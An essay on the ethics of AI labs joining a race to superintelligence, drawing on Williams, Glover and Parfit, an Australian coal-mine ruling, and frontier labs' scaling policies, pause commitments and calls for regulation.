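The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism for and against*, imagined a young chemist named George who has poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him work in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The colleague answers that the job won't disappear if George refuses it. It will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would push the research along with more zeal. The argument runs:

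1. The laboratory will fill the job whatever George does.
2. The other chemist would do more harm in it than George.
3. People should do whatever leads to the best outcome.
4. So George should take the job.

A lab that says it races more carefully than its rivals is making the same argument, with superintelligence in place of the weapons.

Williams thinks that George should refuse, and rejects line 3. It implies what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. His own argument goes roughly like this:

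1. People have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others do.
2. They act with integrity when their actions come from their deepest commitments.
3. If the best outcome always decides, other people's plans can force them to give up those commitments.
4. So the best outcome does not always decide.

Williams doesn't think integrity always comes first, either. In his other example, a traveler named Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thinks Jim should probably do it, but denies that this is obvious.

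Integrity is a good reason for a researcher who abhors the race to turn down a job at a frontier lab, but a weaker reason to think the lab acts wrongly. The keen chemist has no objection to nerve gas, so he gives up no integrity by making it, yet his work is at least as bad as George's would be. A company founded to make AI safe can also reply that its deepest commitment requires it to build AI.

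The "someone else would do it" defense is stronger for George than for a careful AI lab, because George keeps the keen chemist out of the job by taking it. When a careful lab joins the race, its careless rivals keep racing. George's situation would match the lab's if the weapons laboratory hired both men and George had to hope that he made the discoveries first.

Williams also disregards the example George sets for others because George's role isn't public enough for it to matter, but a leading lab's role is. He warns that stories like these leave out other options and how the person got into the situation. Some of the people who now cite the AI race helped to start it, whereas George did not found the weapons laboratory.

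### When nobody seems to make a difference

Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, starts with a scientist in George's position. He points out that if "someone else will" is a good defense, it is hard to think of a crime it wouldn't excuse, since somebody can always be found to work as a hired killer. But he also believes that consequences decide what is right, so he can't dismiss the argument the way Williams does.

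One mistake is to treat a tiny harm as no harm. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal the lunch of one of 100 villagers. The next week they feel guilty and change their method. Each plate holds 100 beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers again have no lunch. Glover concludes that if a hundred such acts cause a noticeable harm, each has caused a hundredth of it.

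The same applies to labs that each speed up the race a little. Suppose twenty labs each bring superintelligence forward by nine days. Together they bring it forward by six months, which adds 3 percentage points of risk at the toy model's rate of half a point a month. Each lab's share is 0.15 points, or 12 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people.

Dividing up the harm doesn't help when an act really makes no difference, as with three companies that would each reach superintelligence in 2030 even if the other two quit. Here Glover looks at side effects:

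1. What matters is the total outcome of an act.
2. "Someone else will do it" covers only the most direct part of that outcome.
3. The other effects may be worse if I take part.
4. So the claim can't justify taking part by itself.

George could do useful research elsewhere. Refusing on principle might make weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues. If he took the job and worked as slowly as he dared, he would have to deceive people every day, and the habit might spread to the rest of his life. Glover pays special attention to what he calls spirals, such as a run on a currency, in which each person who sells gives others a reason to sell. A lab that joins a race because everyone else is racing can contribute to such a spiral.

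But Glover accepts that the side effects will sometimes favor taking the job. He also drops the question "What if everyone did that?" because, once it describes the situation fully, including the more eager person who would otherwise take the job, it leads to the same answer as asking about one person's act. Holden Karnofsky likewise thinks the question misleads a developer whose rivals differ from it.

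Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, goes further. Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman made any difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Applied to AI, Parfit's answer becomes:

1. An act that makes no difference alone can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.
2. By racing, several labs together put everyone in danger.
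3. This lab's racing belongs to that set.
4. So it can be wrong even if it makes no difference.

The careful lab will dispute line 3. Parfit defines the group responsible as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If it didn't have to be the smallest, the group of gunmen could include Fred Astaire, since the man would also have lived if Astaire and the two gunmen had all acted differently. All three companies in the example belong to the responsible group by this test.

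Two more of Parfit's cases show what could exclude a lab from the group. In the first, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y, who would have killed him even without the poison, kills him painlessly before it takes effect. Parfit says both act wrongly, although Y spared the man some pain. In the second, Y can save a bystander's life only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man at once. Y does it, but would not have done so if the man had been healthy. Parfit thinks Y does the right thing and X is "the real murderer".

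A careful lab sees itself as the Y who saves a bystander. The comparison holds only if the lab makes people safer and is racing only because its rivals are. A lab that would build superintelligence anyway, for the money or the medical benefits, is more like the Y who would have killed a healthy man. By Parfit's reasoning, it may be acting wrongly even if it lowers the risk. Someone who cares only about outcomes can object that the fault is in Y's character, not his act, since the victim was better off. Joe Carlsmith, who would see no case for building superintelligence if everyone else agreed to stop, comes closer to meeting the second condition than a developer who would still want to build it.

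Suppose that two labs each race only because the other does, and either would stop if it saw the other stop. Then either could end the race by stopping. Each lab's racing makes a very large difference, so neither can use the defense.

### The price of clean hands

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, can make a much stronger case for the careful lab. If the lab joins, the risk to eight billion people falls from 30 percent to 28.25 percent, which saves 140 million lives on average, more than the population of Japan. If it refuses so that it won't be the one to build the dangerous machine, it leaves other people at higher risk to avoid responsibility itself, even though it makes no difference to those who die which company's AI killed them.

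Glover makes this argument against what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. He illustrates it with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*. An old woman in a lake of fire once gave a beggar an onion, and an angel uses that onion to pull her out. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers. The onion breaks, and she falls back into the lake.

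Williams had anticipated the charge that it would be self-indulgent of Jim to refuse the captain's offer. He replies that the charge is circular, because it depends on Jim treating his reluctance as an unpleasant feeling, when Jim experiences it as the judgment that shooting a villager is wrong. This is a fair reply, but Glover points out that people can examine such a judgment and decide that it was exaggerated. Someone who is horrified by experiments on animals may consider the medical value of the experiments and change their mind without losing integrity.

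A reader doesn't have to be a consequentialist to think that 140 million lives matter. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice*, argues that every moral theory should treat making a difference as one important consideration. A theory that gave no weight to those lives would be hard to believe.

So if the estimate is right and the lab has no better option, the consequentialist reply seems to me too strong to dismiss.

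It also sets a demanding standard, because the lab has to choose its safest option, not just one that is safer than quitting. In the toy model, a developer that stayed a little behind the frontier lowered the risk by 1.4 percentage points, while one that led and brought superintelligence forward by six months lowered it by only 0.25. The difference is 92 million lives on average. A lab that leads because leading earns more puts other people at greater risk for the sake of its revenue, just as a lab that refuses to build puts them at greater risk to avoid being complicit.

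### A coal mine in New South Wales

Courts have had to decide whether this kind of argument works. Gloucester Resources, an Australian company, wanted to dig a mine that would produce 21 million tonnes of coal over 16 years. State planners refused permission in 2017, and the company appealed. It argued that steelmakers would need the coal anyway, so without this mine investors would open others in countries such as India and Indonesia. Its expert added that Australian mines meet some of the world's highest environmental standards, so emissions could rise if mining moved abroad. AI developers argue similarly when they say they race more carefully than others would.

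The NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) rejected a mining company's argument that others would mine if it did not, mostly for lack of evidence. Experts from both sides agreed that other Australian mines, already open or approved, could meet the demand, so mining was unlikely to move abroad. India and Indonesia might also follow Australia's lead instead of opening new mines. The company had offered no evidence of how prices and supply would respond. The judge, Brian Preston, also found the argument's logic flawed, since an unacceptable harm does not become acceptable because a "hypothetical and uncertain alternative development" might cause it too.

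AUSPUBLAW's *Wrong place, wrong time* (2019) says the judge's review of the expert evidence allowed him to dismiss the argument. But he refused the mine mainly because of the harm to the valley's landscape and community, rather than the climate, according to *Gloucester Resources case*, a summary on an Australian environmental law website. Earlier Australian decisions had accepted versions of the company's argument, which the summary calls the "Drug Dealers Defence".

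The burden of proof is the part of the ruling that carries over best to AI. The company wanted to do something harmful, so it had to show that others would do the same or worse if it didn't. Likewise, a lab that says a careless rival would take its place should have to show that this is true, and that an equally careful rival wouldn't take its place instead.

But a leading lab's rivals already have chips, staff and models, so the judge's point about logic, as he worded it, doesn't apply to them. Each tonne of coal also does its own damage, and opening a clean mine first can't stop a dirty one from polluting. A careful lab, however, might prevent a careless lab's catastrophe by reaching superintelligence first or by giving that lab better safety methods. The court was also judging somebody else's project and could apply the same reasoning to the next applicant, while a lab that quits binds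 only itself. The ruling is therefore a better guide for a government that licenses AI developers than for a developer deciding alone.

### People who never agreed

The villagers beg Jim to accept the captain's offer, which would cut each villager's chance of dying from 100 percent to 5 if he picks his victim at random. By contrast, nobody has asked the world's eight billion people whether they want a lab to build superintelligence.

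The lab could answer that they would agree if they understood the choice, since 28.25 percent is better than 30. But they may not believe the lab's numbers, and many might prefer that nobody build it. The villagers would no doubt also prefer the captain to go home, but Jim can't arrange that, whereas a leading lab has at least some influence over whether the race continues.

The objection that no one consented to the risk also applies to the lab's rivals, and the careless ones impose a larger risk. That doesn't excuse the careful lab, just as a burglar isn't excused because another burglar is worse. Whether the lab may take part depends on why consent matters. If consent limits what each lab may do, the careful lab violates that limit however much good it does. If the aim is instead to reduce the risks that people face without their consent, the lab may serve that aim by taking part.

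Williams gives some support to the idea of a limit. He argues that even if the world's goodness consisted entirely in people keeping their obligations, it wouldn't follow that I was obliged to make others keep theirs. But he also doubts that any type of act is wrong whatever the consequences. So the lack of consent is a serious objection to the careful lab, though a large enough reduction in risk could outweigh it.

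Blame also depends on what a lab's leaders know. Ignorance may partly excuse rival leaders who sincerely believe that superintelligence will be safe. The careful lab's leaders can't claim ignorance, because they have described the danger in public. They may therefore have less of an excuse than their rivals, even if they do less harm.

### Three labs

A lab that lowers the total risk from 30 to 28.25 percent and has no safer option is best described as choosing a lesser evil. It can't claim the surgeon's kind of justification, because the people it endangers never agreed, but they would be in more danger if it stayed out. The usual duty after a lesser evil is compensation, as when the merchant is paid for the lost cargo. Nobody can compensate the victims of human extinction, so this lab has to meet its duties in advance.

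Another lab leaves the risk at exactly 30 percent, so it prevents nothing and can't call itself the lesser evil. It could still say that it makes nobody worse off, as politicians say about selling weapons to oppressive regimes. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument and replies that such sales often do make the victims worse off. Even when they don't, Parfit's two gunmen show that making no difference is not enough to justify an act. The lab may have an excuse if it had good reason to expect that it would lower the risk but was wrong. Commercial pressure is a poor excuse, because a lab that would only lose money by stopping has an alternative. Williams similarly remarks that the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative".

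The last lab also lowers the risk to 28.25 percent, but makes its founders very rich. Suppose the captain had offered Jim a million dollars as well. Nineteen villagers would still go free, so the money wouldn't make it wrong to accept, but it would give everyone else a reason to ask how hard Jim had looked for another way out. The founders also have a reason to overestimate the good they do. If they overestimate their 1.75-point reduction by two percentage points, the lab actually increases the risk by 0.25 points. They therefore need stronger evidence than a lab with nothing to gain would, preferably from people they don't pay.

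It would also be hard to justify Jim keeping the million dollars. The private fortunes of the lab's founders don't make anyone safer, although the lab may need most of its revenue for chips and salaries if it is to lower the risk at all.

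## What leading developers owe

A lab that takes part in the race as the lesser evil has to meet its duties in advance, and how much it owes depends on its position in the race. "Others will build it anyway" is a strong reply from a company in fifth place, because four rivals have better systems, but the leading company has no such rival to point to.

### Why the defense weakens at the front

Suppose the leading company could finish a more dangerous system in January, and its nearest rival could match it in July. The leader would be right that someone else would build the system by July, but from January to July the danger would exist only because the leader created it.

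A pause also does more when the leader makes it. Suppose the leader could finish a new system in January, six months before anyone else. If it waits four months, nobody has the system until May, and the leader is still two months ahead. So a leader can hold back the frontier for nearly as long as its lead without losing first place. A pause by any company behind the leader wouldn't hold it back, because the leader would still finish in January.

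The leader also sets a pace that others follow, because rivals copy its methods, train on its models' answers and raise money by pointing to its success. Amodei defends being in front because it strengthens his "race to the top" on safety, but he adds in a footnote that the approach still works to some extent from behind. If a company can encourage good practices from second place, it needs another reason to be first. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, which he considers a poor trade because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate.

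A leading company can slow down and remain ahead by using up only part of its lead, though it loses income and some of its protection against misjudging a rival. A careful company might object that this punishes it for winning and lets careless companies that don't slow down end up in front. They would end up in front only if leaders had to give up first place.

American companies as a group may be able to slow down for longer than their lead over China suggests. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage is its roughly ninefold lead in computing power for AI, rather than its lead of a few months in research. As AI takes over more of the research, the country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments, which would help it make up for lost time. Parrack acknowledges that this could fail if China pooled its chips and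 American companies couldn't, or if export controls broke down. The argument works better for a joint American slowdown than for one company slowing down alone, since no leading American developer has nine times the chips of its closest American rival.

### Slowing down while ahead

Anthropic has tried to turn this duty into a written promise but has weakened that promise over time. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy set a level of protection for each level of capability. GovAI explains that Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach the next level before the protections were ready.

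The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent global catastrophe. From October 2024, the policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without comparable safeguards. If it did, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate them.

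Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons besides the danger of letting careless rivals set the pace. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest protections by itself. A report by the research organization RAND said that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

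What remains of the promise to slow down is in Appendix A of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and was apparently still current in mid-November. It makes these commitments:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
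- **Rivals have strong safeguards.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.
- **One rival has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could match it at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

The policy doesn't specify how long a "significant" lead is. If it means three months, a company nine months ahead could have to delay for up to six months, while a company three months ahead would not have to delay at all.

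A model counts as highly capable once it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It does so if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. In the policy's example, more chips and better algorithms together make training nine times as powerful in a normal year. Doubling the speed would fit two normal years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain.

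Anthropic has rewritten this definition twice since February. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) put the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Since July, progress has had to actually speed up, so a model that only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed would not count. Anthropic says the threshold has proved hard to define, which is probably true, but this also means the company can adjust the test that decides when it must slow down.

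The test may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that those models posed little risk of catastrophe.

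Even if Anthropic has such a model now or will soon, its first commitment requires no delay, because OpenAI is roughly level with it. The second commitment applies only if every rival with a comparable model has strong safeguards. Zinner also quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and its later admission that this had already happened once. A promise to slow down at a threshold is worth less if the company learns late that it has crossed it.

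Holden Karnofsky, who led much of the work on version 3, describes these commitments as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and thinks their benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small. He points out that Anthropic often can't tell how good a rival's safeguards are, or even how capable the rival's unreleased models are.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made promises that depend on their competitors. OpenAI's 2018 Charter said that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping. It suggested that this might apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The safety frameworks that OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2025 have clauses that work very differently:

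| Document | What happens among rivals | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | A careful project gets close to AGI first | Stops competing and helps it |
| Anthropic's Appendix A (2026) | Nobody else will soon have a highly capable model | Delays until it contains the risk or loses its lead |
| Anthropic's Appendix A (2026) | Everyone with such a model has strong safeguards | Delays until its own are as good |
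| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Someone releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May lower its own requirements |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | May not adopt all of its own |

The Charter and Appendix A call for more from a company when its rivals are careful or far behind, while the 2025 clauses let it do less when they are careless. OpenAI limits its clause by promising to admit the change publicly, to check that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to stay more protective than the rival. Still, a company with a short lead and careless rivals is much more likely to find a reason to loosen its safeguards than a reason to stop.

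The promise in OpenAI's Charter is the most generous, but the company decides whether a rival is careful enough to deserve its help. It would have to make that decision when winning looked possible and its staff and investors had the most to lose.

Anthropic's recent delay of its next pretraining run shows that a company can slow down without a clear lead. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The delay let Anthropic move more staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic says it will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Appendix A of its policy didn't require either step, though Anthropic has stated in the policy since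 April that it may pause in other situations too.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving toward the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and likens Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps to build the next one to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Over six generations of models, the waits would add up to 84 days. That is a large part of Anthropic's lead over the best open-weight models, but very little time if aligning superintelligence takes years. Amodei and Häggström can both be right, because a delay can be long relative to the gap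 between competitors and still be too short to solve alignment.

### Spending the lead on alignment

A company that justifies its lead in AI by promising to do alignment research has to do enough of that research to make up for the harm it causes by taking part. If it uses its lead to build products instead, it gives up the benefit that was supposed to justify that lead.

The best-known attempt to quantify this duty is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give its Superalignment team 20 percent of the company's computing power over four years. The team reportedly never received that share.

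Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share of computing power would have shrunk, because the promise covered a fifth of the company's 2023 chips, not a fifth of what it owned later. If a company's computing power triples every year, a fifth of the original amount is only 0.7 percent of the total after three years. The pledge also left open whether the team would get its share evenly over the four years or mostly at the end. A useful pledge would specify a share of each year's computing power and let an outsider check it.

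Developers have since published more about how they work, but a clear figure for how much effort goes to alignment is still hard to find. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks, informing the public about them and supporting regulation. That is too vague for a rival to compare itself with, or for a regulator to check whether the share has fallen. More usefully, Anthropic has begun to publish measurements of how it divides its computing power, and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

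Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models both safer and more profitable, so a company that pledged a fixed share of its resources to alignment could count work toward the pledge that it also presents to investors as product development. Karnofsky would rather aim for the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". He worries that expensive safety measures with modest benefits will provoke a backlash, and thinks companies do best with public goals that are ambitious but achievable.

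There is some evidence for this. Karnofsky believes that the old policy made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been. This required cooperation from many teams with other priorities. The new policy is meant to repeat this success with a published roadmap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, to build an internal method that could find such tricks at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by January 2027, but it finished in October.

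That is a real achievement, but it concerns misuse by people rather than alignment. Anthropic also chose the goal and graded the result itself. Meeting goals of this kind can show that a company is working hard, but it could meet them all and still leave the central alignment problem unsolved. A leader about to build superintelligence needs its progress on alignment to keep up with its progress on capabilities. If alignment is falling behind, the company should move more of its chips to alignment, even if doing so hurts the company.

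### Candor and binding rules

The defense depends on other people's failure to stop the race. A company that relies on it therefore has a duty to tell those people what it knows, and to support rules that would make the defense unnecessary. Dickens wants companies to admit that their safety plans are dangerous last resorts, and *Claude's Constitution* comes close to such an admission.

Amodei's latest essay is more reassuring. He writes that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small" and that a pause is undesirable as well as infeasible. This presents Anthropic's plan as a good one that needs care, rather than the best of several bad options. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and thinks Anthropic's strategy makes no sense unless it is true. Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research "nebulous". If Amodei sincerely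 believes the risk can be very small, he isn't hiding anything by saying so, but he would be more candid if he also told readers how likely he thinks Anthropic's plan is to fail and what the company would do if it did.

Anthropic has a better record of asking for binding rules. In June 2026, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he called for mandatory tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate AI research. His November proposals would let the government block dangerous training runs inside a company as well as public releases. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could go further in most areas. Lifland expects bitter disputes over which models to block, but still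 prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

Leading companies also have an obvious interest in such rules. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models threaten their business. Axios expected people to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

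One way to judge a proposal is by whom it would slow down. Amodei's recommended wait of 60 to 90 days covers models with significantly greater capabilities than before, so it would delay the leaders most and leave a company that was catching up mostly unaffected. A rule that required every small developer to hire an expensive team of auditors would slow small developers more than the leaders. A leader's support for the wait is therefore better evidence of good faith than its support for the audit rule.

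Anthropic's policy also requires it to cover its lobbying in some of the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. This requirement applies when Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to a danger that others would create anyway. The report must then compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees Anthropic.

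This rule is sensible because it makes the company put the defense in writing and show that it has tried to make the defense unnecessary. But it applies only after Anthropic has called the risk high, so a company that keeps finding the risk low never has to give this account. It would be better to include this account in every report, especially since regulation takes years to pass and a company needs to start asking for it before the danger is high.

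The US government has asked the whole industry for voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord covers more than superintelligence as researchers use the word, because the administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Amodei writes that the accord advocates steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators.

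*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These dates are more useful than a general promise to be careful because anyone will be able to see whether the companies meet them. But the companies are to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, and none of the deadlines limits how fast they build AI. A leading developer that says it can't slow down without binding rules should ask Congress to make the audits compulsory and to limit the speed of AI development.

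### Leaving the race

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic may one day have to pause alone. He thinks several plausible situations would justify it, both for the likely results and for other moral reasons. He has written a private document about them and may publish a version of it. In public he has said only that much depends on the political climate, what evidence of danger Anthropic could provide, and whom that evidence would convince. He also wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with a high-risk system if an industry-wide pause looked possible.

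Amodei's condition is simpler. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic's 2023 *Core views* similarly says that if alignment turned out to be essentially unsolvable, the company would gather the evidence and warn the world so that it could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. These conditions depend on what Anthropic's leaders believe, so outsiders can't tell whether they are close to being met. They also leave out the case that worries many critics most, in which alignment is possible but nobody solves it in time.

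In the toy model of counterfactual impact, a developer that was no safer than its rivals did more harm than good after very little acceleration. This suggests a condition that outsiders could check. If independent evaluators found that a leader's models and safeguards were no better than those of its closest rival, the leader would lose most of its case for staying in the race.

Karnofsky opposes turning any such condition into a binding promise. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of its models reaching the old policy's higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no realistic way to have the required protections ready by then. In that case, the policy would have forced a pause, perhaps for years, which he thought would be bad for the world as well as for Anthropic. He also argues that harsh consequences distort judgment, because staff are under pressure to find a model safe if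 finding it dangerous would stop the whole company.

It can also be hard to tell when a model becomes dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer show that its models were of little use to someone making biological weapons. Nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky concludes that a company may have a dangerous model long before it can convince anyone else of the danger, so a pause at that point could achieve little.

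Critics reply that version 3 broke a promise. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it was later tempted to act otherwise. He argued that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when its rivals did, the policy could have said so. Others accepted that Anthropic would revise the details as it learned more, but had not expected it to drop the promise to pause. They asked what a company has committed to if it can rewrite a commitment whenever the commitment would constrain it.

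Karnofsky answers that he always expected large changes and that making this one was difficult. He began pushing for it in February 2025, a year before it happened. He says he hoped such policies would improve companies' safety work and lead to regulation, and never saw a voluntary pause as their main purpose. He now considers unilateral commitments to pause a mistake and wishes the original policy had not so strongly appeared to make such a commitment.

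The critics seem right that Anthropic broke a promise. Since 2024 the policy had included an exception for cases where rivals were careless, and using it would have obliged Anthropic to acknowledge the danger publicly and press for regulation. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic says that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, which means it removed the promise before the exception applied. When asked why the company had not waited until it needed the exception, Karnofsky said that waiting would not obviously have been wrong, but that he leaned against it.

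It may still have been right to break the promise, if keeping it would have handed the lead to more dangerous companies. But breaking it also damages trust, and the defense makes that damage worse. In an assurance game, developers slow down only if they believe each other's promises, and a company that has dropped one demanding promise will find it harder to convince its rivals that it will keep the next.

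A company could instead promise to disclose when it goes past its own limits. METR, which developed the idea of these policies with Karnofsky in 2023, suggested that a company might continue past those limits if rivals were racing ahead, but would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky would now soften some of that language. Such a promise still avoids his main objection, because a company that thinks a pause would do harm can continue as long as it does so openly.

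Karnofsky's most interesting argument for staying in front is that the leading company can most credibly propose that everyone stop. People will discount warnings from a company that is behind because it has an obvious reason to want a stop, whereas the leader would be giving something up. He also thinks rivals are more likely to accept a pause backed by regulation if they don't expect to win without one.

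If this is why a company wants to lead, it has to offer a mutual slowdown while it is still ahead. In June 2026, Quartz reported, Anthropic said that a pause by one lab would only change who leads, and that a credible slowdown would need several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. Anthropic added that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". These requirements are reasonable, but an offer would also specify what Anthropic would stop doing, what its rivals would have to do in return, and how each could check on the others.

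Amodei's proposed waiting period is closer to one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by mid-January. The framework would be a good place for specific terms.

### Two leaders who can each deny leading

Developers can easily avoid the duties of a leader when none of them is clearly ahead. Suppose company A is one week ahead of company B, and both are 13 weeks ahead of company C, which is careless. A and B are both about to build a highly capable model, and neither knows how to contain the risk.

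| Rule | Does A have to slow down? | Does B have to slow down? |
|---|---|---|
| Delay if no competitor is close | No, B is a week behind | No, A is a week ahead |
| Match competitors if all of them have strong safeguards | No, B doesn't | No, A doesn't |
| Help a careful rival that gets close first | No, A is first | Only if B considers A careful |
| Delay while the careful companies are jointly ahead | Yes, if B does too | Yes, if A does too |

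Under the first two rules, which resemble Anthropic's, A and B can both truthfully say they owe no delay. A says B would build the system a week later, and B says A is about to build it anyway. Together they have about three months they could spend on alignment, and they use none of it. Two companies following OpenAI's Charter would do better only if the one behind trusted the one in front and was willing to stop competing over a one-week difference.

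A small change to Anthropic's first commitment would fix this. The commitment now applies when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a highly capable model. It could instead require that evidence only for competitors that refuse to delay as well. A and B would then have to measure their lead over C instead of over each other.

One developer still has to pause first. A could announce that it will stop at its present level for two weeks, let evaluators confirm this, and extend the pause by two weeks each time B also holds at that level. B would have a week to catch up, so A would give up only its one-week advantage. If both kept extending the pause, they could hold for 12 weeks before C was about to catch up. Two weeks is a small loss, and in the assurance game, when a developer loses almost nothing by slowing alone, slowing is worthwhile if there is at least about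 a 10 percent chance that its rival will follow.

B might treat the pause as an opportunity, as Karnofsky fears some companies would. A would then resume about a week behind B instead of a week ahead. That is a real setback, but A would have learned that B keeps racing when A stops, which each company now only assumes about the other. After the two weeks, A could say that it had stopped, invited B to do the same and watched B carry on. That would be much better evidence for the defense than anything the leading developers have offered so far.
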